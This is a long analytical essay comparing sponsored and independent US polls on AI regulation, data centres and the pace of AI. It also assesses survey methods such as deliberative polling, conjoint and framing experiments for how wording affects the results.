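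The regulated data centre is again the Condorcet winner, but a much weaker one than guardrails were for AI in general. Its 9-point lead over the local ban is only slightly larger than chance could explain, given AIPI's margin of error of 4.2 points on each figure. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, the press release on these questions, describes "majority support" for data centres with guardrails, although the figure it gives is 47%.

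The release makes a more serious mistake about the parties. It reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans (76% in the toplines) would accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from the third pair, in which both options allowed data centres. When people could refuse, Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, and Republicans accepted the regulated data centre by 54% to 29%. A company that relied on the 72% to pick a site in a Democratic town could underestimate local opposition.

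AIPI interprets opposition as depending less on the data centres themselves than on whether they come with rules. The 19-point fall supports this for some voters. But each option that allowed data centres also took a position on regulating AI everywhere, so a person who had no objection to building them could have chosen the local ban in the first pair just to avoid endorsing unregulated AI. The guardrails were also generous, and could include safety and security requirements, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers who needed retraining.

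That package included a rule against helping terrorists make bioweapons but nothing about water, electricity or noise. RealClearPolling cites a Gallup finding that half of the people concerned about local construction mentioned the drain on resources. The 38% who still chose the local ban may mostly have had that kind of objection. A fourth option, a data centre with limits on its water and power use, might have reduced their number further and would have been closer to what a town council can require.

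## Sponsored and independent polls compared

In most of the disputes so far, whoever paid for a poll got a result they liked. That doesn't prove that sponsors change results, since a sponsor may ask about the parts of an issue where the public already agrees with it. A better test is to compare the sponsored poll with an independent one that asked nearly the same question at about the same time. By late 2026 there were enough polls on AI to check several questions this way, including some from a report that a think tank had condemned as propaganda.

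### The argument over Blue Rose's report

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (March 2026) is a set of 19 slides on how Americans see AI and the cost of living, based on several large surveys of online panels since December 2025. Blue Rose is the firm of David Shor, a data analyst who advises Democrats. The firm argued that voters see rising costs and AI as "one unified threat" and have given a clear mandate that nobody should benefit from AI at the expense of the American people.

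| What people chose between | When | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite, or mostly fair | December | Rigged 64, fair 26, not sure 10 |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, or incentives for technology companies | March | Workers 58, companies 20, not sure 22 |
| Limits on AI profits and liability for lost jobs, or whatever profits the market allows | March | Limits 55, market 24, not sure 21 |
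| New jobs, direct payments or no intervention when AI takes jobs | March | New jobs 54, payments 17, no intervention 15, not sure 14 |
| AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful, or mostly beneficial | January | Harmful 69, beneficial 17 |
| Optimism or pessimism about AI's future development | January | Optimistic 44, pessimistic 41 |

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, objected to nearly all of this. Its *Polling as Propaganda* calls the slides a "Democratic Party messaging document" built on leading questions and false choices. ITIF also has a position to defend. It argues that technology that raises productivity also raises living standards, and its article ends by recommending ITIF's plan for workers who lose their jobs.

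ITIF's main example of a false choice is the question about workers. One option was to help people who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was to give companies incentives so that America outcompetes the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Both options have a drawback, but few respondents would mind lower profits at technology companies, while most would mind job losses. Respondents who thought AI would create more jobs than it destroys had no suitable answer.

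The complaint is fair, but ITIF's quotation makes the question look worse than it was. It omits the words about outcompeting the rest of the world, which were the only argument given for the second option. The news site Gizmodo made a similar omission in *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, which quotes the drawback of helping companies but not the drawback of helping workers.

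Pollsters without a client also write lopsided trade-offs. In May, Fox News, whose polls a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly direct, asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Protecting the public led by 80% to 19%, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). Excluding unsure respondents, Blue Rose's 58–20 result becomes 74–26, a smaller majority than Fox found. The questions differ too much to rule out an effect from Blue Rose's wording, but the Fox result makes it less likely that the wording created the majority.

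ITIF also claims that Blue Rose primed people by presenting a rigged economy as fact before measuring their views. The slides give little support for this. The phrase about technology that will "further stack the deck" comes from Blue Rose's summary, not from a question. The people who called America rigged chose between that statement and its opposite in December, before the surveys about AI. Still, Blue Rose didn't publish the question order within each survey. On 11 March it asked the same sample about helping workers and about a list of fears, such as AI eliminating entire industries. If the fears came first, they could have raised the 58%.

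ITIF is mostly wrong to complain of selective reporting. It accuses Blue Rose of leading with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be harmful and burying the near-even split on optimism. Both figures are on the same slide, under a heading that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI", and neither is in the opening summary.

The same slide has a second question about optimism, on AI's long-term impact on society. Only 18% were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure. (The missing 14% presumably chose a neutral answer that Blue Rose left off the slide.) Independent polls support this gloomier result rather than the 44–41 split, which ITIF describes as "actual public sentiment". When The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked almost the same question on 9–11 May, 25% were optimistic and 51% pessimistic. In the summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 18% expected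 AI to have a positive impact on the country over ten years, 39% a negative one and 35% an equal mix. The 44–41 question was about AI's "future development", and some people may have taken that to mean whether the technology would keep improving.

ITIF's objection to mixing up the cost of living with AI is stronger. The slides include no question about whether people connected the two, so the "unified threat" is Blue Rose's interpretation. The 64% result doesn't mention AI and could introduce an argument against almost any large industry. Blue Rose used it again in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a presentation for the campaign group America Is All In.

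Blue Rose's figures also suggest that naming AI adds to people's worries. Fifty-six percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned when the question gave no cause. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the general question also covers job losses caused by AI. YouGov found the same illogical pattern in 2023, when more people feared human extinction from particular causes than feared extinction in general.

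### What a message test can show

Blue Rose's last slide summarises experiments measuring how much each of more than 1,000 short videos raised support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with economic populism raised support more than those on other topics. The example script claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. It promises a guaranteed new job, protected income of up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, all at the expense of corporations and billionaires.

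ITIF calls this "optimizing disinformation" and notes that no estimate in mainstream economic research is close to 75%. Blue Rose gives no source for the figure, and an advert can persuade people without being true. But ITIF also treats everything earlier in the slides as suspect. Nothing suggests that people watched the videos before answering the survey questions, so the last slide is weak evidence that those answers are wrong.

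Blue Rose was looking for a winning theme for Democrats, so it had good reason to ask about corporate profits and lost jobs, and less reason to ask whether AI saves people time. The firm also helped with *Polling on AI usage* (2025), a survey by the research institute Epoch AI that asked 5,660 adults how they use AI. A report's purpose is therefore a better guide to its slant than the pollster's name.

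Message tests are legitimate. A campaign that can afford only one advert needs to know which argument works, and a randomised experiment is a sound way to find out. But the results show the views of people who have just heard a chosen argument, and most of the public hasn't heard it. Reporting those results as what the public already thinks is misleading, even if every number is correct.

Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, describe a good example from Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive groups and politicians. On 4–8 December 2025, Navigator polled a base sample of 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in panel. It tested two replies to an argument for building more data centres to boost the economy, create jobs and keep up with China:

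| Reply | Net score |
|---|---|
| Build them in a way that protects consumers and the environment, and make technology companies pay their fair share | +44 |
| Slow or stop the "rampant construction", which drains energy, harms health, raises costs and makes "tech billionaires even richer" | +4 |

A net score like this is normally the share who prefer the reply minus the share who prefer the original argument. For a progressive candidate, the 40-point difference is useful evidence that asking for conditions works better than attacking construction itself. It is much weaker evidence of whether Americans want data centres. A developer could cite the +44 as approval for building, and an environmental group could cite it as a demand for restrictions.

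Russell and colleagues report a plainer question from the same survey. When asked about a data centre in their own community, 36% of respondents were in favour, 32% were opposed and 32% were unsure. Support therefore led opposition by 4 points, and the answer option about slowing or stopping construction led by the same margin. Most respondents had heard little or nothing about new data centres, so they probably drew much of their thinking from the answer options.

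The test can't show why the first reply did so much better. The first reply contains requests that hardly anybody opposes, while the second is a string of accusations, so the policy, the tone or both could explain the gap. The advice may also be out of date. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July, so a reply that called for slowing construction might do better now.

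### Is AI moving too fast?

Blue Rose's question about the pace of AI is the easiest to check, because several news organisations and research centres asked something similar in 2026. In January, about six in ten voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the exact figures. Pew Research Center asked on 17–23 February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and The Economist and YouGov asked twice in three weeks. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked on 24–28 September (Ortutay and Sanders). The table gives the percentages.

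| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Registered voters | 59 | 33 | 6 | Not given |
| Blue Rose Research, January | Online panels | 57 | 26 | 2 | 15 |
| Pew Research Center, February | Adults | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 71 | 27 | 2 | Not offered |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
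| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults, probability panel | 64 | 27 | 8 | Not given |

Blue Rose, the firm ITIF accused of stirring up alarm, found the lowest share saying "too fast", at 57%. The Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May found the highest, 71%, with almost identical wording. Blue Rose asked how people felt about "the current pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing", and YouGov asked how they felt about "the pace at which AI is advancing". The main difference was that only Blue Rose offered a "not sure" option. Excluding people who chose it raises Blue Rose's figure to 67%, much closer to YouGov's.

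YouGov ran two polls three weeks apart, and only the second let people answer "don't know". In the first, 71% said AI was advancing "too quickly". In the second, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was "advancing too quickly or too slowly", and 65% said "too quickly", a drop slightly larger than chance would explain. This doesn't necessarily mean concern fell, because among people who gave an opinion the share was 74%, a little higher than before. YouGov (2026) presented the 65% and 71% together and described the questions as similar, without mentioning the difference in answer options.

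When unsure respondents are excluded, the six polls range from 60% to 75%, with Blue Rose in the middle. Pew Research Center's 63% becomes 75%, the highest of the six. Fox News has the lowest share, perhaps because it asked about the use of AI, and people may be happier with how fast others adopt AI than with how fast the technology advances. It is harder to explain why AP-NORC found 8% who thought AI was developing too slowly when most of the others found 1% or 2%.

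In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 51% of adults thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. That figure doesn't belong on this list, though it would be easy to include by mistake. The question measured surprise, and people can be delighted by something that surprises them.

The totals also don't show how the parties differ. In YouGov's second poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders report that by September, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans did. Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown by then, which may have influenced his supporters. But the polls used different panels and wording, so the gap may not have grown as much as it seems.

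### Has the government done too little?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the best independent measure of whether people want more regulation, because it asked mostly the same people the same question twice. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Between 17 February and 20 March, 65% of 1,330 adults answered "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Between 16 June and 19 July, the figures among 1,320 adults were 68%, 22% and 8%.

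The rise from 65% to 68% was 2.5 points before rounding, and the true change could plausibly be anything from a 2-point fall to a 7-point rise. Among the 1,241 people Annenberg surveyed both times, the average change was 3.4 points, with a plausible range of −0.3 to 7.1. This estimate is more precise because it follows the same people, but its range still narrowly includes zero.

Other pollsters asked related questions, and each wording makes it easier or harder to join the majority.

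| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 1,397 adults, random telephone sample | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not? | Not enough 74, enough 13 |
| Fox News, May | 1,002 registered voters, random sample from a voter file | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | Extremely or very urgent 77 |
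| Reuters/Ipsos, early October | Registered voters | Are the Trump administration and Congress taking AI risks seriously enough? | Administration not serious enough 57, Congress 54 |

Quinnipiac's 74% and Annenberg's 65% come from almost the same weeks, so a change in opinion probably doesn't explain the gap. Quinnipiac offered only "enough" or "not". Anyone who thought the government was doing the right amount or too much had to choose "enough", and only 13% of respondents did. In Annenberg's survey, 34% chose one of those two answers. Spelling out a middle position apparently attracted some people who would otherwise have asked for more regulation or given no opinion.

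Fox's question measures something slightly different. A voter who wants Congress to remove AI rules quickly could also call the matter urgent, though probably few respondents meant that.

The Reuters/Ipsos question is partly about politicians. The 57% includes a third of Republicans, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the poll. Many Democrats would presumably criticise Trump on any subject, and some of his supporters may be reluctant to criticise him even if they want stricter rules. Answers were less partisan when Reuters/Ipsos asked about the rules themselves, with 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favouring stricter regulation. Both results came from the same survey, but a headline about the first makes AI look more divisive than one about the second.

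These polls suggest that about two thirds of Americans want more AI regulation, and that leaving out the middle option can raise the measured share closer to three quarters.

### Where sponsored polls differ

Sponsored polls on general attitudes are close to that baseline, and some are below it. In Russell and colleagues' survey for Navigator, 60% wanted more regulation to limit AI's "potential negative impact on society". That wording gives a reason for regulation and none against it, yet support was lower than in Annenberg's neutral version. In the Bryson Gillette survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, about the same share that wanted more regulation in Quinnipiac's poll.

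Two more of Blue Rose's results have independent counterparts. Blue Rose found that when government and technology leaders say AI will create productivity that benefits everyone, 36% of Americans trust them and 56% don't. The Economist/YouGov poll asked, without mentioning leaders, how likely AI was to create economic gains for everyone, and 36% thought it likely and 63% unlikely. So the low trust Blue Rose found reflects more than dislike of politicians and executives.

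Worry about losing a job varies more, but not because of who sponsored the polls. Blue Rose found 56% concerned about AI taking their own job or a relative's within a year. The Economist/YouGov found 51% very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on. Quinnipiac asked employed people only about their own jobs, and 30% were concerned. Questions that include family members produce higher figures regardless of the sponsor, because they give respondents more jobs to worry about.

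Sponsored and independent polls differ most on particular proposals. TechNet found 71% support for a national AI policy, while Annenberg, which accepted "not sure" as an answer, found that 52% wanted federal leadership. The California Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support for SB 1047 after describing the bill in its own words. Respondents can say whether AI is moving too fast without a description, but most need one to judge a bill, and the sponsor usually writes it.

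Even on general questions, the type of sample can matter more than the sponsor, especially for young adults. In The Economist/YouGov's second poll, which used an opt-in panel, 32% of adults under 30 said they would support a data centre in their community, compared with 22% of older people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, using a probability panel that summer, found the reverse, with 8% of adults under 30 in favour and 17% of those aged 65 and over. Blue Rose and Navigator also used online panels, and both found younger people more positive about AI than older people, whereas Annenberg found them more negative.

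That pattern fits Pew Research Center's warning that opt-in polls are least accurate for young adults. It isn't universal, though. Fox News drew its voters at random, and Balara reports that 69% of those under 30 called AI regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. Young people who are registered to vote may differ from those who aren't. Until this is resolved, a claim that the young are especially keen on AI, or especially hostile to it, needs support from more than one poll.

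### What pollsters have to disclose

The code of ethics of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, requires members to disclose how they produced the results they publish. They must name who paid for the survey and who carried it out. They must also give the exact wording of the questions and answer options, along with anything respondents saw beforehand that could reasonably have influenced their answers. Finally, they must state which population the survey represents, how they found respondents, how and when they interviewed them, how many they interviewed, and how they weighted the answers.

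In its topline, the Annenberg Public Policy Center gives the wording, dates, type of panel and full results for both surveys, and explains that the percentages include people who weren't sure. It also gives the design effect, which measures how much precision a survey loses through weighting and other features of its design. In the summer survey this was 1.67, so the 1,320 respondents were only as informative as a simple random sample of about 790 people (1,320 ÷ 1.67). That raises the margin of error from 2.7 points to 3.5. With these details, a reader can see that the rise from 65% to 68% is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

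Blue Rose's slides include most of the question wording, the survey dates, the number of respondents and their source, which was online panels. They do not include a client's name, a margin of error, an explanation of the weighting or the order of the questions. The order is the most important omission here, because knowing it would largely settle ITIF's charge that the poll primed respondents.

AAPOR's code applies to pollsters, not to journalists, who can leave out what a pollster discloses. 商傳媒's report on the Reuters/Ipsos poll gives a dozen percentages but not the sample size or the exact question. Gizmodo's account of the Blue Rose slides omits the video experiments that show why the firm wanted the research. Sponsors can also be slow to disclose details. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised its SB 1047 numbers before it released the full results.

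Disclosure does not prevent a slanted poll either. TechNet listed its questions in order, so readers can see that arguments about China came before the question whose result it publicised. Because the disclosure rules cover only the results a pollster publishes, a sponsor can ask forty questions and release the ten it likes. The AI Policy Institute's press release on SB 1047 omitted an unfavourable result, which readers can see only because the institute had published the whole questionnaire.

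## Survey methods that test or reduce wording effects

Disclosure helps readers spot a slanted question, but only after the pollster has asked it. A pollster can also try to prevent the slant, as AIPI did when it wrote questions about SB 1047 with a critic of the bill, or measure it with a split ballot. To study opinion on AI, researchers have also used more elaborate methods, including showing people the arguments on both sides, bringing them together to discuss a law, varying a proposal's features at random, and letting people answer in their own words. These methods still require someone to choose the arguments, experts, features or categories.

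Briefing people first, or having them deliberate, also changes what a poll measures. An ordinary poll aims to measure current opinion, which is what people would say today with whatever they happen to know. These two methods aim to measure informed opinion, which is what people would say after learning about the issue and weighing the arguments. Current opinion is the better guide to how the public would react if a law passed tomorrow, and informed opinion to whether people would stand by that reaction once they understood the law. For an obscure bill, there may be hardly any current opinion to measure. Informed opinion can depend on the briefing, since people who read a different one might reach a different conclusion.

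### Reading both sides before answering

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs people on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against it before asking what they think. From 30 July to 7 August 2025, it gave a 20-minute questionnaire about AI to 1,202 adults from opt-in panels. Its report, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes the questionnaire with the results.

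One proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. The government, or a third party it approved, would run the tests. Respondents read five arguments for this "pre-testing" and five against, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each was. They then saw the proposal again and said whether they favoured or opposed it. Most of the other proposals came with four arguments each. According to the Program for Public Consultation's press release, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side had checked that the briefings were balanced and the arguments were the strongest available.

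The table gives the percentages for the five domestic proposals. Where one side had several arguments, it gives the lowest and highest percentages of respondents who found an argument convincing.

| Proposal | Convinced by arguments for | Convinced by arguments against | In favour, 2025 | In favour, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing of AI that makes important decisions | 77–84 | 59–69 | 79 | 81 |
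| Government audits of such AI already in use | None shown | None shown | 78 | 77 |
| Disclosure of training data to the government on request | 78–80 | 59–66 | 74 | 72 |
| Labels on public deepfakes | 83–84 | 53–57 | 80 | 83 |
| No deepfakes in campaign adverts | 82 | 53–56 | 80 | 84 |

Majorities found each argument convincing, including those against regulation. The first argument for pre-testing was convincing to 83% of people and the first argument against it to 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts this because it assumes that most people can see reasons on both sides. Acquiescence could also produce it, because calling a reasonable-sounding paragraph "somewhat convincing" takes little effort. The sides were further apart on the stronger answer. Between 33% and 47% found the arguments for pre-testing "very convincing", compared with 19% to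 25% for the arguments against.

These results are good evidence against the suspicion that people support AI rules only because pollsters hide the objections. Respondents read five objections to pre-testing, thought most had some merit, and still supported the proposal by almost four to one.

The 79% probably overstates support a little, though. The final question had no "not sure" option. Just before it, respondents had rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". 70% gave it a 6 or higher, so at least 9 of the 79 points must have come from people who thought pre-testing was just tolerable or worse.

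The questionnaire also always put an argument in favour first and an argument against last, though the researchers could have reversed the order for half the sample. Nobody gave an opinion on the proposals before reading the arguments, so the survey can't show whether the arguments changed any minds. Audits got 78% support with no arguments of their own, but respondents had just read ten arguments about a very similar proposal, so this result doesn't establish that the arguments made little difference.

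The choice of arguments matters more. Some of the arguments for pre-testing described real harm, such as a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, which had the highest "very convincing" score of the ten. The arguments against were mostly about principles and costs. This may be how opponents argue, since a footnote traces the first of them to the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF. But none of the arguments against the five domestic proposals mentioned China or any other country, although opponents often argue that regulation would stop the United States becoming the dominant force in AI. The press release opens with the White House making that claim and presents the survey as the public's answer.

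A larger survey deals with part of this problem by comparing many policies in the same format. CSAIP, a group that works on economic policy for AI, worked with Blue Rose Research to test 79 policies on 56,000 people, again with arguments on both sides. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) says the group tested so many policies because "all popularity is relative". If the format adds ten points to every policy's support, the ranking stays the same, but it would change if the pollster wrote better arguments for some policies than for others.

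### Deliberating about Colorado's AI law

People can learn only a limited amount from reading ten paragraphs alone. In deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin began developing in the late 1980s, they also discuss the issue with each other. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the goal as finding out what "a representative microcosm of the public" would think if it had the time and resources to consider the issue properly.

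The organisers first survey a representative sample. Participants get briefing materials, talk in small groups, question a panel of experts, and then take the survey again. A control group answers the questions without deliberating. If support for a law rises by 12 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group over the same period, the organisers can attribute about 8 points to deliberation. America's New Majority Project had no control group in its survey about China.

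In October 2025, Stanford University held a deliberative poll on the Colorado AI Act, a state law about algorithms that help make decisions about people, rather than chatbots and other generative AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use these systems. The lab's summary doesn't give participants' opinions before and after the discussions.

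*Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes an earlier Stanford event in which 523 Americans met in Dallas in September 2019 to discuss five divisive subjects, including immigration and health care. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21% after they discussed the cost. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that most divided the parties.

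Deliberation may not produce similar shifts in opinion on AI rules. Fishkin's largest shifts came on proposals where the parties started far apart, whereas 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats in the Maryland survey favoured pre-testing. The baby bond is perhaps more relevant, because support for it collapsed when people considered its cost. Deliberation might also reduce support for an AI rule that turned out to be expensive, even if both parties favoured it beforehand.

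The Colorado event was also small. The usual margin of error is about 7 points for 202 people and nearly 14 for 52. Comparing the same people's answers before and after gives a more precise estimate of how much they changed, but any claim about what informed Coloradans want from their own law is based on only 52 people. People who agree to spend time discussing algorithms may also differ from those who decline in ways that weighting can't correct.

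The organisers have a lot of influence over what participants learn. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes the procedure for three events on Stanford's online platform. Polling firms recruited the participants, who received payment and read arguments for and against each proposal. An agenda typically had three to six proposals. Participants wrote and ranked the questions for the experts, but they didn't pick the experts or the agenda.

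The agenda deserves particular attention when companies are involved. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers a Stanford event with Meta about AI chatbots. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents at an "Industry-Wide Forum", according to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. That is a sensible topic, but someone who thinks companies shouldn't deploy agents at all would have wanted a different one.

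Informed opinion can also go out of date. Colorado has since rewritten the law that the Stanford participants discussed. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that companies using these systems no longer have to carry out lengthy impact assessments, and that existing discrimination law replaces a specific duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". The revised law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a comparison of the two versions by FPF (2026), a privacy think tank. A polling firm could ask about the revised law within days, but repeating the deliberation would require new briefing materials and another few hundred participants.

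### Varying the features of a rule

The AIPI and Chamber of Commerce polls on SB 1047 described the bill differently in almost every clause, so nobody can tell which clause mattered most. Conjoint experiments are designed to separate such effects. Researchers describe each proposal as a short list of features, choose the features at random, and ask people to pick between two proposals at a time. Because each feature varies independently of the others, they can estimate how much it affects people's choices.

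Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 on 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Their proposals had three features:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" | Strengthen "technological innovation in AI" |
| Author | Government authorities | Technology firms |
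| Level | National | International |

Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the order of the three areas and of the features.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when its purpose was safety. Who wrote the rules, and at what level, made only about a quarter as much difference. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government to technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The preference for safety held in every country except China, where it was weak and could have been due to chance.

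The 12-point effect is much smaller than the gap in the Fox News poll, where protecting the public beat promoting innovation by 80% to 19%, partly because the 12 points are an average over all pairs of proposals. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. The effect in the other 57% must have been about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57). So when one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, people chose safety by roughly 61% to 39%.

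That is still far from 80 to 19. The seven-country average includes India and China, where the preference was weakest, and respondents also had to weigh two other features. The main analysis includes careless respondents, who pull every result towards 50–50, although Lundgren and Tallberg found the same pattern among attentive ones. A conjoint experiment is better at showing which features matter than at estimating the size of a majority.

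An experiment that asks people to choose between proposals can test only the features its designers include. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, every proposal was a regulation, so people who wanted none still had to pick one. They took care to describe the options in similar language, but "people's safety" is hard to oppose, and neither purpose was presented with a drawback. They separately found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries, but they measured it by asking whether people agreed that "AI requires regulation", a format that encourages people to agree regardless of their views.

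They acknowledge that three features with two versions each leave out much of what real laws contain, but still conclude that the American approach is "least consistent with public preferences, including among US respondents". Their results support this conclusion for purpose and authorship, but not for level, because Americans had no clear preference on level. A general preference for safety also doesn't show whether Americans would choose SB 1047, the FRONTIER Act or some other law. A conjoint experiment that varied the fines, the $100 million threshold and the regulator would reveal much more about the dispute in California.

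### How far a short text moves opinion

The arguments in a poll are a problem only if they change the answers. Framing experiments measure whether they do by giving randomly chosen groups different information, or none, and then asking everyone the same questions.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some Americans a text about how AI can save energy and others a text about how much energy it uses. A control group read neither. The 2,142 participants, not counting those excluded for inattention, rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 42.

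The negative text raised support for regulation by 5.4 points and the positive one lowered it by 4.2, though chance could explain the second change. Both shifts are small on a 200-point scale. The negative text lowered people's rating of AI's impact on the environment by 29 points and the positive one raised it by 21, so the texts evidently changed beliefs about that impact about five times as much as support for regulation. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

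The positive text was about energy efficiency in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. That may explain why the positive text had a larger effect, 15 points, on support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, which was close to its subject.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a larger experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They wrote three fictitious political statements about AI and automation. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents read one statement or none, then said whether politicians should intervene.

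Without a statement, 64% of respondents wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0, so pollsters can't assume that a balanced introduction leaves answers unchanged. This may be because people notice risks more than benefits, or because a politician promising to do two things about AI makes action sound normal.

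"Intervene" is also vague, because the optimistic politician promised to intervene too, in AI's favour. When people chose from nine specific policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation. Survey answers also commit respondents to nothing. Almost 43% said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points.

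Responses to the optimistic and pessimistic statements differed by about 9 points, far less than the 31 points between the AIPI and Chamber of Commerce polls on SB 1047. A majority wanted intervention after reading either statement. But the texts Battiston and colleagues used were about jobs, and those Brodeur and colleagues used were about energy. A text about losing control of AI, or about losing to China, could have a larger effect.

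### Asking people what they had in mind

Even a carefully balanced question can mean different things to different people. In 2025, the polling firm Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI had more benefits than drawbacks, at 42% to 41%, while Pew Research Center found that 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos asked for a judgment and Pew asked for a feeling. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* argues that people were also thinking of different things when they read "AI".

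On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether they agreed with Ipsos's statement that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, while others had pictured search algorithms, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Most had considered only AI's effects on individuals, such as saving them time. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance.

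| What people considered | Agreed that benefits outweigh drawbacks (%) | Disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62 | 10 |
| At least some effects on society | 31 | 39 |
| Everyone | 50 | 20 |

This difference probably helps explain why polls about using AI get more positive answers than polls about regulating it. But Second Raven goes too far in writing that the outcomes were "determined entirely" by what people had in mind, because it didn't randomly assign people to think about themselves or about society. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up its effects on society, and some may have mentioned lost jobs to justify an answer they had just given. Zaller and Feldman faced the same difficulty when they asked people to explain their answers. An experiment could test Second Raven's explanation by first asking one random group about AI's effects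 on their own lives and another about its effects on society.

Second Raven also predicts that opinion will reverse sharply as more people think about society. By its own figures, the reversal would take a while. Even if thinking about society did cause the difference, about 87% of people would have to do it before the two sides were level, compared with 36% in the survey.

The survey also did not reproduce the result it was meant to explain. Second Raven calls its result, 50% agreeing and 20% disagreeing, "familiar", but Ipsos had found twice as many people disagreeing with the same statement. The sample or the answer options must have differed in a way the interviews don't explain.

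Question wording still affects answers when people speak freely. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* reports a survey from March and April 2026 in which 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone. People leaned against AI in warfare when asked about it generally, but more were in favour than against when asked about AI processing targeting data in Iran. Slingshot presents the method as a way to hear opinions that people raise "without being led", yet one woman began her answer about jobs with "If AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", which sounds much like a phrase from the question.

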